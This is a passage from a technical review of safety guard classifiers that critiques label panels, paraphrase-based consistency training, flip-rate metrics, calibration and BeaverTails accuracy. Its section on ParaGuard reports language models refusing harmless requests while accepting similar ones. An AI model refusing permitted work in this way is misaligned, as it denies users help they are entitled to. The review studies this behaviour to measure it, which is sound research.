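| Safe if any judge votes "safe" | +26.6 | +23.4 | +0.8 | +2.1 |
| Fixed phrases only | +1.2 | +3.3 | +5.2 | +13.3 |
| Fixed phrases, then majority | +3.7 | +5.0 | +2.7 | +9.9 |
| Fixed phrases, then safe if any judge votes "safe" | +12.1 | +14.9 | +1.1 | +4.1 |

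The responses and votes were the same in every row, so the rule alone changed the apparent gain for the smallest models from 8.5 to 26.6 points. Han and Takahashi chose the majority rule because the optimistic rule inflated the gains for the two groups of smaller models. They had no human labels, so the comparison does not measure missed harm or false alarms and cannot show which rule was most accurate.

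Their three judges were also unanimous on only 22.4% of the 275,966 responses across all the tests, which included general knowledge questions. Three judges choosing between two labels by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time. For the Qwen 1.7B models, the patch reduced safety by 22 points according to the Gemma judge alone, but raised it by 3.5 points according to the majority vote. (The single-judge figure leaves out one of the four models.) A vote still produces a definite label when judges disagree this much, but that label deserves little confidence.

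Han and Takahashi compared a sample of the majority labels with verdicts from another language model. On HarmBench, the two matched in 90.5% of cases where the panel was unanimous and 71.1% where it was split, which supports accepting unanimous votes and referring split ones for review. On a cybersecurity benchmark, they matched in 39.3% of unanimous cases and 53.0% of split ones, so unanimity did not indicate reliability there, although the unanimous sample contained only 28 responses.

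Yang and colleagues used a form of referral to label their benchmark of 37,660 prompt-response pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 each labelled every pair as safe, unsafe or disputed, and the next step depended on how much they agreed.

| Votes | Provisional label | Share that people checked |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | The shared label | 20% |
| Two against one | A fourth model, Opus-4.8, decides | 40% |
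| All three differ | Opus-4.8 decides | 80% |

Three safety experts checked the samples without seeing one another's decisions, and their final label replaced the models' label. Most human effort therefore goes to samples on which the models disagree, which fits the finding in *Jagged Judges* that split votes identify unstable verdicts. The procedure's weakness is that 80% of unanimous labels receive no human check, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss errors the judges share. The 20% sample could show how common such errors are, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often the experts overturned a unanimous label.

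### From panel labels to guard models

These studies measure the judges, and none of them compares the flips and accuracy of a guard model trained on a single judge's labels with those of one trained on a panel's. Cheng and colleagues come closest by comparing majority and soft labels, but they pooled votes from people and language models and did not measure flips in their main experiments.

The arithmetic suggests that panel labels would help less with stability than with accuracy. Voting removes scattered errors, which lower a guard's accuracy somewhat, but it keeps the errors that occur when a cue misleads most of the judges, and a rewording can add or remove such a cue. A direct comparison would need human reference labels, because if the same panel labelled the test set, a guard would score higher by copying the panel's errors. Yang and colleagues warn benchmark builders against a similar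 overlap, and none of the four models that labelled their benchmark is among the seven guards they tested on it.

Developers could also pool votes across wordings as well as across judges. Suppose three judges label five wordings of a harmful response, and only one wording opens with an apology. If the apology misleads all three judges, a vote on that wording alone gives "safe". Pooling all 15 votes gives "unsafe", because only three are wrong, and all five wordings can receive that label. Pinneri and Louizos similarly aggregate one model's scores over paraphrases, but a panel would add protection against a weakness peculiar to one model. Pooling would not help with a misleading cue that appears in most of the wordings, and it would create wrong labels whenever a rewording had changed the correct verdict.

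## Whether a paraphrase keeps the correct label

Every form of consistency training, like vote pooling, assumes that all the wordings in a set have the same correct label. Developers usually use language models to write and check the paraphrases, so some sets will contain a false paraphrase, a rewording whose correct label differs from the original's.

### How a false paraphrase harms training

Suppose a guard model gives a hateful remark a safety score of 0.15. Four rewordings drop the insult and are harmless, and the model scores them 0.60, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. The model has classified all five correctly. But the skew-aware target for the set is 0.88, so training pushes the model to rate the hateful remark as safe with high confidence. Using the mean (0.68) or the median (0.85) as the target would also teach the model to label the remark safe.

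If only one of the four paraphrases had become harmless, the target would probably be low, and the model would learn to reject a harmless text. Human labels don't prevent this error if the developer copies the original's label to every paraphrase.

False paraphrases also distort the flip rate. If each paraphrase had an independent 3% chance of changing the correct label, about 26% of sets with ten paraphrases would contain at least one such change. A perfect guard would then have that same flip rate, and training could lower it only by making the guard less accurate.

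### The filter that Pinneri and Louizos used

Pinneri and Louizos used the same model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write the paraphrases and to judge them. They instructed it to keep the same meaning and tone when writing, but to judge whether two sentences express the same meaning "regardless of style", so the filter did not check tone.

Pinneri and Louizos tested the judge on the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), which has 1,379 sentence pairs in its test set. Three people had rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5. Pinneri and Louizos counted a pair as equivalent if its average rating was at least 4, which means very similar with minor differences. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that were equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the judge accepted. The numbers of accepted pairs in the table were calculated from the reported percentages.

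| Minimum confidence in "yes" | Pairs accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 301 | 64.1% | 57.1% |
| 0.90 | 99 | 77.8% | 22.8% |
| 0.95 | 59 | 83.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.98 | 24 | 91.7% | 6.5% |

Without a confidence cut-off, more than a third of the accepted pairs were not equivalent. Precision reached 92% only when the judge accepted just 24 pairs, and with so few pairs the true precision could plausibly be between 74% and 98%.

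Pinneri and Louizos report over 90% precision for the judge on high-similarity pairs, which is consistent with the strictest setting in the table. But they describe the confidence cut-off as optional and do not state which setting they used for the training data. They checked two small sets of human-written refusals and agreements by hand, but they describe no similar check of the automatic paraphrases.

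The filter may have worked better in training than on STS-B, because a model asked for a paraphrase should usually produce one, whereas only about a quarter of the STS-B pairs were equivalent. If 80% of the candidates were true paraphrases and the judge made errors at the same rates as on STS-B, about 96% of the accepted paraphrases would be true even without a confidence cut-off. If errors were also independent, about 36% of sets of ten accepted paraphrases would still contain at least one false one.

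The results may also be worse, because a model that misunderstands a sentence when rewording it may make the same mistake when judging the result. If Qwen accepted half of its own false paraphrases, precision in the same example would fall to 82%. If Pinneri and Louizos favoured sets with widely varying scores when they selected the training data, they would also have kept more false paraphrases, because a good guard gives different scores to texts with different correct labels.

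### When a change of tone changes the label

Some of Pinneri and Louizos's examples show how hard it is to judge whether a paraphrase is equivalent to the original. The table gives scores from Llama Guard 3 8B, with the original's score first. The examples come from a test on styles absent from the training data, so they do not directly show what the training sets contained.

| Original | Paraphrase | Scores before training | Scores after training |
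|---|---|---|---|
| "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions." | "They should go back to their own country." | 0.50 and 0.02 | 0.19 and 0.06 |
| "Don't let anyone in." | "Prevent any unauthorized access." | 0.21 and 0.90 | 0.12 and 0.44 |
| A demand to keep people with mental disabilities out of society | A recommendation to separate them for their own protection and society's benefit | 0.26 and 0.87 | 0.09 and 0.25 |

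In the first pair, the original could describe a legal duty, such as that of diplomats whose posting has ended. The paraphrase expresses an opinion in words that people often use to insult immigrants. If both sentences should be labeled "unsafe", training improved the model by lowering the original's score. But if the original should be labeled "safe", training replaced a score on the threshold with a clear error. The correct labels depend on who "they" are and whether the policy covers hostile tone.

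The second pair is easier to assess. "Don't let anyone in" excludes everybody, while "Prevent any unauthorized access" is an ordinary security instruction. The model rightly gave the instruction a high safety score before training, but judged it unsafe afterwards. In the third pair, by contrast, the polite version still calls for segregation, so training corrected a serious failure to flag it.

A stricter check of meaning would catch some of these problems. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) had native speakers reject any paraphrase that changed a claim, whether by omitting something or by changing the modality, such as from "must" to "should". These rules would probably exclude the first two pairs. But the speakers were also told to ignore differences of style, so a paraphrase that only removed an insult could pass.

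### How language models reword offensive text

Paraphrasing appears to remove insults often. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then classified a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which.

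| Class of the original | Paraphrases in the same class |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% |
| Informal | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | 37.9% |
| Taboo | 15.6% |

Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or polite. Some changes of class must reflect disagreement between the linguists, but random disagreement would move sentences in both directions about equally, and the movement was strongly towards milder classes.

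The classes describe offensiveness, not safety. One of the originals asks a harmless question about HIV risk but uses a slur. Removing the slur could change the verdict under a policy on hate speech but not under one on medical advice. Pinneri and Louizos also used a different model and asked it to preserve tone, so their paraphrases may have softened the originals less.

A language model used to check the paraphrase may not detect the softening. The linguists found that paraphrasing made taboo sentences milder by 1.7 points on average on a four-point scale, while Qwen 2.5 14B's own classifications implied a shift of only 0.6. That model is newer and larger than the judge that Pinneri and Louizos used.

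Paraphrasing may have softened some of the unsafe originals until they were harmless, which could explain part of their high baseline flip rates. The guards' tendency to pass too many harmful texts could produce the same pattern, and only human labels for the paraphrases could separate the two causes.

Other methods of rewording change labels less often. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) manually checked texts that had been reworded automatically. Replacing words with dictionary synonyms changed 5% of labels, as did having a language model fill in hidden words. Translating a text into another language and back changed 1.5%. Most of the label changes affected hateful texts.

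Language models can also keep a hostile tone. For example, in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula et al., 2024), a model reworded "This dude needs a tall glass of STFU" as a need for a big dose of "shut the hell up". The style changes that Eiras and colleagues tested also altered almost no labels. The type of harm probably explains much of the difference, because instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous in any style, while an insult may depend on a single word.

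Imperfect rewordings can still help in ordinary training. Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, report that training on model-rewritten abusive text seems to improve results across datasets. Consistency training is riskier because a false paraphrase affects the target for every other text in its set.

### ParaGuard and refusals of harmless prompts

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a paraphrase collection called ParaGuard to test whether language models refuse harmless requests inconsistently. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing benchmarks and generated five variants of each. Some variants change the vocabulary or level of formality, and others make alarming keywords softer or harsher.

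Each variant had to pass three automatic checks:

- Its sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's.
- Its character overlap with the original could not exceed 0.90, which excluded trivial edits.
- Its average risk score from three safety classifiers had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70.

Anonto and colleagues describe no human check. Their similarity requirement of 0.60 is loose, but a change of meaning matters less here than in Pinneri and Louizos's sets, because if every variant is harmless, every refusal is an error, whether or not the variants mean the same thing. The check for harmlessness is a bigger weakness, since a prompt with a medium risk score may still be harmful.

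The researchers measured how often nine language models refused prompts, and detected refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't". For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They combined differences in the model's token embeddings, token probabilities and uncertainty into a confusion score. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with a score of at least 0.75.

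| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost equally often, but their confusion rates differed by a factor of about 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the refusal rate does not show how consistent the refusals are. The cut-off of 0.75 exaggerates the difference between the models, because it lies just above Mistral's average confusion score (0.737) and well above Qwen's (0.670).

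The confusion rate also differs from a flip rate. The search for similar prompts covered all accepted prompts, including variants of other originals, so a refused prompt and its nearest accepted neighbours may not be paraphrases of each other. ParaGuard therefore gives evidence that models refuse some harmless requests while accepting similar ones, but it does not measure how often a faithful rewording changes the decision.

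### Instability on borderline cases

Even a faithful paraphrase raises a problem if the original has no clear correct label. *Not Self-Decidable*, by Anthony Rhodes, provides relevant evidence from a task outside safety. Four language models read single conditions taken from rules and decided whether a fixed procedure could check each one or it needed judgement. For example, a program can check that a firm keeps logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" needs judgement.

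Rhodes called a condition borderline if the four models disagreed about it. The conditions they all agreed on served as controls. He reworded both groups in two ways. In one, a language model wrote paraphrases and checked their meaning. In the other, he placed each condition in fixed, neutral templates, which involved no language model and left little room for the meaning to change. The table shows the share of conditions on which a model contradicted its original answer.

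| Model | Paraphrases, borderline | Paraphrases, control | Templates, borderline | Templates, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

Most models flipped more often on borderline conditions, although Llama flipped less often on them under templates. Some increase is expected given how Rhodes chose the cases, because models are likely to disagree about conditions close to their decision thresholds, where small changes in wording have the most effect.

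Rhodes argues that the models are making errors, since they agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but gave firm, opposite answers on borderline ones. But he had told them not to hedge, so firm answers are weak evidence of confidence. Comparing types of rule gives better evidence. GPT-4o called 18% of conditions in regulatory texts checkable and Llama called 63% checkable, but on rules for an AI agent the shares were 85% for GPT-4o and 66% for Llama. If each model applied its own fixed standard, GPT-4o should have been stricter on both types.

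Some of these cases may instead have no settled answer, and Rhodes concedes that this is true of part of the borderline group. Detailed instructions with worked examples reduced disagreement on the EU AI Act from 65% of conditions to 34%. Across the regulatory texts, however, the newly agreed answers matched the reference labels only 58% of the time, compared with 76% when different but equally valid examples were used. This suggests that the examples partly determined the answer, although the reference labels came from a language model and may be wrong themselves.

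Training can correct a guard model's error, but if the policy does not settle the case, any verdict that training imposes on all the wordings is arbitrary until someone clarifies the policy. A soft label can record the doubt in the meantime.

Developers could find out which explanation applies by asking several people to label each wording separately under the same policy. The table shows three possible results for a pair of wordings that a guard model treats differently.

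| Votes for "safe", first wording | Votes for "safe", second wording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | The guard model made an error |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | The paraphrase changed the correct label |
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | The policy does not settle the case |

### Relabelling, dropping and pairing

The most direct remedy is to relabel every paraphrase. Paying people to do this is expensive, but they can check a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong. If about 5% are wrong, a sample of 200 gives an estimate within about three percentage points.

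Using a language model is cheaper but can introduce new inconsistencies. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the model Haiku labelled about 1.25 million online comments. It caught 65% of the comments that the reference labels called toxic, but also flagged 19% of the others. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.25. If a labeller wrongly flagged 19% of harmless wordings independently, it would label at least one wording "toxic" in 88% of sets of ten harmless wordings. The real share would be lower because errors on similar wordings tend to coincide, but new labels from a poor labeller could still train a guard to change its verdict when only the wording changes.

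A developer can instead use a second model to check the paraphrases for specific failures. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score how faithful each paraphrase was, then used GPT-5-mini to score the same paraphrases. For texts with negative statements, GPT-5-mini's prompt included instructions to flag reversed sentiment and hedging that softened the original. The share of paraphrases accepted by the first model that the second model rejects gives a rough estimate of the first model's errors, but it misses errors that both models make.

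Dropping contested sets avoids training on doubtful targets. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, keeps an example only if at least four models agree on its label. Even so, human annotators agreed with the final labels 81.6% of the time on average. Dropping contested sets also removes many borderline texts, where flips are most common, so a guard trained and tested on the remaining sets could look more stable than it would be in use. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, instead keeps examples on which two model judges disagree and sends them to a human adjudicator.

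Developers can also turn some false paraphrases into useful training data by giving each wording its own correct label. Contrastive training can then teach the classifier to distinguish the two wordings, which reduces the risk of over-invariance. Several datasets already contain such pairs. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) presents more than 8,000 pairs in which a language model removed the hatred from a text and then checked that the content was unchanged. *CausalDetox* (2026) and *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) generate one toxic and one non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence.

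CausalDetox asks a model to paraphrase a sentence in a "polite and completely non-toxic way", but a politely worded call to segregate disabled people is still harmful under many policies. If a training dataset labels the polite version harmless, a classifier can learn to treat polite text as safe. The label must therefore come from applying the safety policy to each finished text, not from the instruction that produced it.

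## Whether the reported gains are real

A guard model can become more stable and more accurate because it gets better at telling safe texts from unsafe ones, or because training shifts its scores without changing that ability. Pinneri and Louizos report the main joint gain in stability and accuracy, and their appendix has enough detail to test these two explanations.

### How the binned flip rate can fall without any change of verdict

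The binned flip rate sorts originals by the model's own scores, so anything that moves the scores also changes which texts are in each bin. Temperature scaling shows the problem clearly. This standard correction for overconfidence divides the logit of each score p by a constant T, the temperature:

p_T = σ(ln(p / (1 − p)) / T)

The function σ turns a logit back into a probability. If T is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5. With T = 5, a score of 0.02 becomes 0.31 and a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. Dividing a logit by a positive number does not change its sign, so no score crosses 0.5, and every verdict and label flip stays the same.

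Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdicts, as Pinneri and Louizos explain, but it lowered the average binned flip rate of their six original models from 36.1% to 21.1%. For ShieldGemma 2B, the rate in the ambiguous bin fell from 51.4% to 3.0%. At T = 5, that bin covers original scores from about 0.004 to 0.996 instead of 0.25 to 0.75, so it includes many texts that the model had confidently scored as safe and that almost never flip. For the two Granite Guardian models, the average rose.

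The paper reports rates but not counts, so the counts in the next table are reconstructed from its rounded percentages. They reproduce every rate it reports for Llama Guard 3 1B in these three conditions, but doubling all of them would fit equally well and leave the proportions unchanged.

| Sets with a label flip | Original model | With temperature scaling | After skew-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
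| Confidently unsafe originals | 21 of 28 | 9 of 16 | 3 of 41 |
| Ambiguous originals | 20 of 26 | 43 of 91 | 68 of 147 |
| Confidently safe originals | 16 of 2,000 | 5 of 1,947 | 18 of 1,866 |
| Average of the three rates | 50.9% | 34.6% | 18.2% |
| All originals | 57 of 2,054 | 57 of 2,054 | 89 of 2,054 |

After training, the flip rate, averaged across bins, was 64% lower, but the number of sets with a flip was 56% higher. Training had moved many texts that rarely flip into the two small bins, each of which counts as much in the average as the large one.

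The same method gives 24 flipped sets for Llama Guard 3 8B before training. After training, the model had about 30 just among the originals it judged safe. The percentages for the other four models do not determine the counts as clearly.

Pinneri and Louizos found the lowest average, 8.2%, when they combined their training with temperature scaling. They present this as evidence that the two methods work together, but the last step, from 14.9% to 8.2%, changed no verdicts.

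Some of the printed averages also don't match the bins they summarise. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B after training, the bins are 0%, 15.81% and 0%, which average 5.27%, but the paper prints 9.14%. It prints 24.66% for Llama Guard 3 8B, where the bins average 27.84%, and 15.65% for ShieldGemma 9B, where they average 16.00%. These errors nearly cancel, so the headline reduction is still about 58% after correcting them.

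### Flips on each side of the threshold

A split at the decision threshold avoids part of the problem, because temperature scaling cannot move a text's score across 0.5. The next table compares the rates after skew-aware training with the baseline rates given earlier.

| Guard model | Originals judged unsafe | Originals judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
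| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |

The average rate fell by about a third, from 68% to 45%, among originals judged unsafe, but rose from 1.6% to 2.6% among those judged safe.

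Training can still change which originals are in each group by changing the verdicts on them. In the reconstruction for Llama Guard 3 1B, 31 of the 39 originals judged unsafe had a flip before training, compared with 32 of 87 afterwards. The share with a flip more than halved because the model judged 48 more originals unsafe, while the number with a flip barely changed. After training, the model judged 55 originals unsafe in every wording, up from 8. But it also judged at least one rewording unsafe for 57 originals that it passed, up from 26.

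The first change is an improvement if the 55 originals are harmful, and the second is a new source of false alarms if the 57 are harmless. Without human labels, the flip rates cannot show whether these responses are harmful. Raising the decision threshold would produce a similar pattern, but it would not explain why the scores of paraphrases moved closer together in the paper's plots. Training therefore probably did reduce some of the sensitivity to wording.

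### Results on unfamiliar styles

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the models on four styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate speech. They report only binned rates for this test.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
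| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |

Fourteen of the 18 rates fell, including all six for confidently unsafe originals. The four that rose matter to an operator because three of them are for confidently safe originals, by far the largest group in the main test. After training, the larger Granite Guardian rejected at least one restyled version of more than a quarter of the responses it had confidently passed. The average rate for confidently safe originals fell from 18.2% to 16.4% across all six models, but it rose from 12.0% to 13.6% when the smaller Granite Guardian is excluded.

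The stability gain therefore carries over to new styles mainly for texts that the models reject. The bins changed here too, so even that gain may be smaller than it appears.

### Calibration improved where models were overconfident

Pinneri and Louizos describe a two-way link between consistency and calibration and report that training reduced calibration error by up to 40%. The largest reduction in their tables is about 35%, and whether the error falls or rises depends on the model family.

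| Guard model | Calibration error before | After training | After training and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 4.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4% | 42.8% | 22.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4% | 44.4% | 23.7% |

According to the paper, Granite Guardian's calibration was maintained, but its calibration error nearly doubled in the smaller model and rose by half in the larger one.

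Training may simply have made the models less confident, which would explain the results without a deep link to consistency. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma began far too confident, so they improved. Granite Guardian began close to the right level and became underconfident. The fitted temperatures support this explanation. The best temperature for the Llama Guard models fell from 5.0, which appears to be the highest value allowed, to about 3 after training, so they needed less correction. For Granite Guardian, it fell from about 1 to 0.75 in the smaller model and 0.57 in the larger. A temperature below 1 pushes scores away from 0.5, so the fit was restoring confidence that training had removed.

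### What accuracy on BeaverTails measures

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset behind the accuracy figures. The researchers took provocative questions from earlier red-team collections and had Alpaca-7B, an early open model, generate several answers to each. The version that Pinneri and Louizos used has 30,207 question-answer pairs, 42.68% safe and 57.32% unsafe, so a classifier that always answers "unsafe" would score about 57%.

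Both ShieldGemma models do worse than that. ShieldGemma 2B had an accuracy of 47.75% and an F1 score of 0.617 before training. A classifier that always answers "safe" would have an accuracy of 42.7% and, if F1 treats "safe" as the positive class, an F1 score of 0.598. ShieldGemma's results are close to these because it labeled about 94% of the responses safe.

The class balance confirms that "safe" is the positive class in the paper's F1 scores. After training, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 83.29% and an F1 score of 0.812. If "unsafe" were the positive class, the model would have correctly flagged 36.1% of all texts. Since 57.3% of the texts are unsafe, it would have missed 21.2% of all texts, which is impossible because its total error rate was 16.7%.

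ShieldGemma may pass some pairs labelled unsafe in BeaverTails because it applies a different policy, not because it judges poorly. In BeaverTails, a pair is safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in all 14 categories of harm, which include controversial political topics and non-violent unethical behaviour. ShieldGemma judges text against a guideline supplied with each request, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that the model is advertised as covering only four policy categories. A guard that correctly applies a narrower policy will lose accuracy on BeaverTails, and any training that makes the guard stricter will seem to improve it.

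### Better judgement or a stricter threshold

The class balance is known, so both error rates can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores. The next table assumes that the test portion has the same balance as the whole dataset. Its last column is explained below.

| Guard model | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts blocked | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 47% → 57% | 3% → 8% | 1.80 → 1.55 |
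| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55% → 61% | 4% → 7% | 1.90 → 1.74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 76% → 79% | 14% → 17% | 1.77 → 1.75 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 74% → 82% | 9% → 16% | 2.00 → 1.95 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 10% → 15% | 1% → 5% | 0.93 → 0.59 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10% → 12% | 1% → 3% | 0.91 → 0.79 |

All six models became stricter, and the table shows by how much. Per 1,000 texts with this balance, Llama Guard 3 1B caught about 55 more unsafe responses and blocked about 22 more safe ones, which accounts for its gain of about three points. A stricter threshold alone could produce such a gain, because accuracy rises whenever more than half of the newly blocked texts are unsafe. This is likely when most of the test set is unsafe and the model passes too much of it.

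The same changes would reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic. At these error rates, the model's accuracy would fall from about 93% to 89% if 7% of texts were unsafe, as in ToxicChat, and would stay the same if about 36% were unsafe. Qwen3Guard's results similarly depend on whether a strict or loose reading of its "controversial" class suits the test set.

Pinneri and Louizos argue that the accuracy gains show a change in what the models have learned, because temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. This rules out multiplying the logits by a constant as the source of the gains, but it doesn't rule out adding a constant to them. Subtracting 1 from every logit would turn a score of 0.60 into 0.36 and change the verdict, although the ranking of the texts would stay the same.

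The last column of the table is a rough attempt to separate the two explanations. It uses a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of unsafe texts caught) − z(share of safe texts blocked)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the scores of safe and unsafe texts form two bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold changes both shares but not d′, while better judgement would increase d′. It fell in all six models, though only negligibly for Granite Guardian. The calculation depends on the shape of the curves and the exact proportion of safe texts in the test set. If that proportion were 45%, for example, d′ would rise slightly for the larger Granite Guardian, from 1.84 to 1.92. The figures fit a shift towards stricter verdicts and give no clear sign of better judgement.

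For the smaller Granite Guardian, even the rise in accuracy is doubtful. One table in the paper shows an increase from 80.10% to 80.47%, while another shows a decrease from 79.94% to 79.81%.

A direct test would compare the models at the same false-alarm rate. The original Llama Guard 3 1B blocked about 3% of safe texts and caught 47% of unsafe ones. Researchers could lower the trained model's threshold until it also blocks 3% of safe texts, and check whether it still catches more than 47% of unsafe ones. If it does, training has improved its ability to tell safe texts from unsafe ones. Precision and recall would also be more informative than accuracy alone, provided that researchers report them at several thresholds. An equally easy test would give the original model a threshold chosen on a few hundred labelled texts and measure how much of the trained model's gain over it remains. Even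 if none remained, label-free training would still have the advantage of finding a useful shift without those labels.

### How disagreement limits measurable accuracy

The reference labels contain errors and disputed judgements too. In the version of BeaverTails that Pinneri and Louizos used, a single crowdworker labelled each pair, and a quality-control team re-evaluated the labels. In a larger version, where each pair had 3.34 annotations on average, Ji and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" 81.68% of the time.

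*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives a limit on annotators' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose each annotator is right with probability a, and one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two annotators are then both right at least a² of the time, so they must agree at least that often. The average annotator's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the square root of the agreement rate. For BeaverTails, this limit is about 90%, so a guard that was always correct would match no more than about 90% of labels from single annotators, and a guard could score higher only by reproducing their mistakes.

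The agreement rate alone does not show why people disagree. If everyone held the same opinion of every text but chose the wrong label by accident 10% of the time, two people's labels would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of texts, and a perfect guard would match 90% of the labels. If nobody made mistakes but opinion was evenly divided on 37% of the texts, two people's labels would also agree on about 82% of texts, but the best possible guard would match only about 82% of the labels.

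In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to separate annotators' accidental labels from their actual opinions. They define an annotator's primary label as the one the person would choose most often if they judged the same text many times, and they estimate the probability that a single annotation differs from it. In many datasets, annotators answer some questions twice as an attention check, which gives a direct estimate. For other datasets, they use a mathematical approximation. The method removes the estimated accidents from the data and compares each of the classifier's verdicts with every annotator's primary label instead of one majority label.

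The correction was large for toxicity classification. Researchers had reported an AUC of 0.95 on a popular set of online comments, but Gordon and colleagues found that even a classifier that predicted every majority label would reach only 0.73 against individual opinions. The correction made little difference for object recognition, where people mostly agree.

Newer methods predict each annotator's judgement separately, but *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models made larger errors on annotators who disagreed more with the others. Having few labels from an annotator did not significantly affect the error. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) recommends measures that, unlike accuracy, precision and recall, do not assume one correct label.

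Disagreement among annotators also complicates calibration tests, as *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues. If 60% of people call a text safe, a score of 0.60 matches their opinions exactly, but a test against the majority label would count it as underconfident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) instead compares confidence with a label drawn at random from the annotators' opinions. A dataset with one annotator per text comes close to this, so BeaverTails suits calibration tests better than its lack of repeated labels might suggest.

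Random label errors shrink a measured gain, so they could not have produced the accuracy gains that Pinneri and Louizos report. If 10% of labels were wrong at random, a true gain of 2.5 points would appear as 2.0. Systematic differences between policies are a bigger risk, because a classifier can then score higher just by shifting its predictions in one direction. *CourtGuard* (2026) corrected some labels in several safety benchmarks to fit a single policy, and traced the conflicts mainly to such differences. In BeaverTails, for example, a harmful question answered with a refusal counts as safe, while many other datasets label the question itself. The review also found borderline cases and mismatched harm categories.

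### What a test of stability training should report

Four additions would make results like these much easier to interpret.

The first measure is the number of paraphrase sets in which the classification flips at a fixed threshold, counted on the same originals before and after training. If researchers want separate rates for safe and unsafe texts, they should group the originals by human label or by the original model's classification, so that each text stays in its group when the scores change.

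Researchers should also report both how often a classifier misses harmful content and how often it blocks harmless content. Artificial Analysis gives both rates in its comparison of guard models because F1 does not show which kind of error a model makes. The right balance depends on the use. A children's service may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while a creative-writing tool may not. When researchers compare a classifier before and after training, they should hold one of the two rates equal.

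A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, is a useful baseline for every figure. Its accuracy on BeaverTails is 57%, and neither ShieldGemma model could beat that. When a trained guard cannot beat this baseline, its results give little evidence about its judgement, whatever its flip rate.

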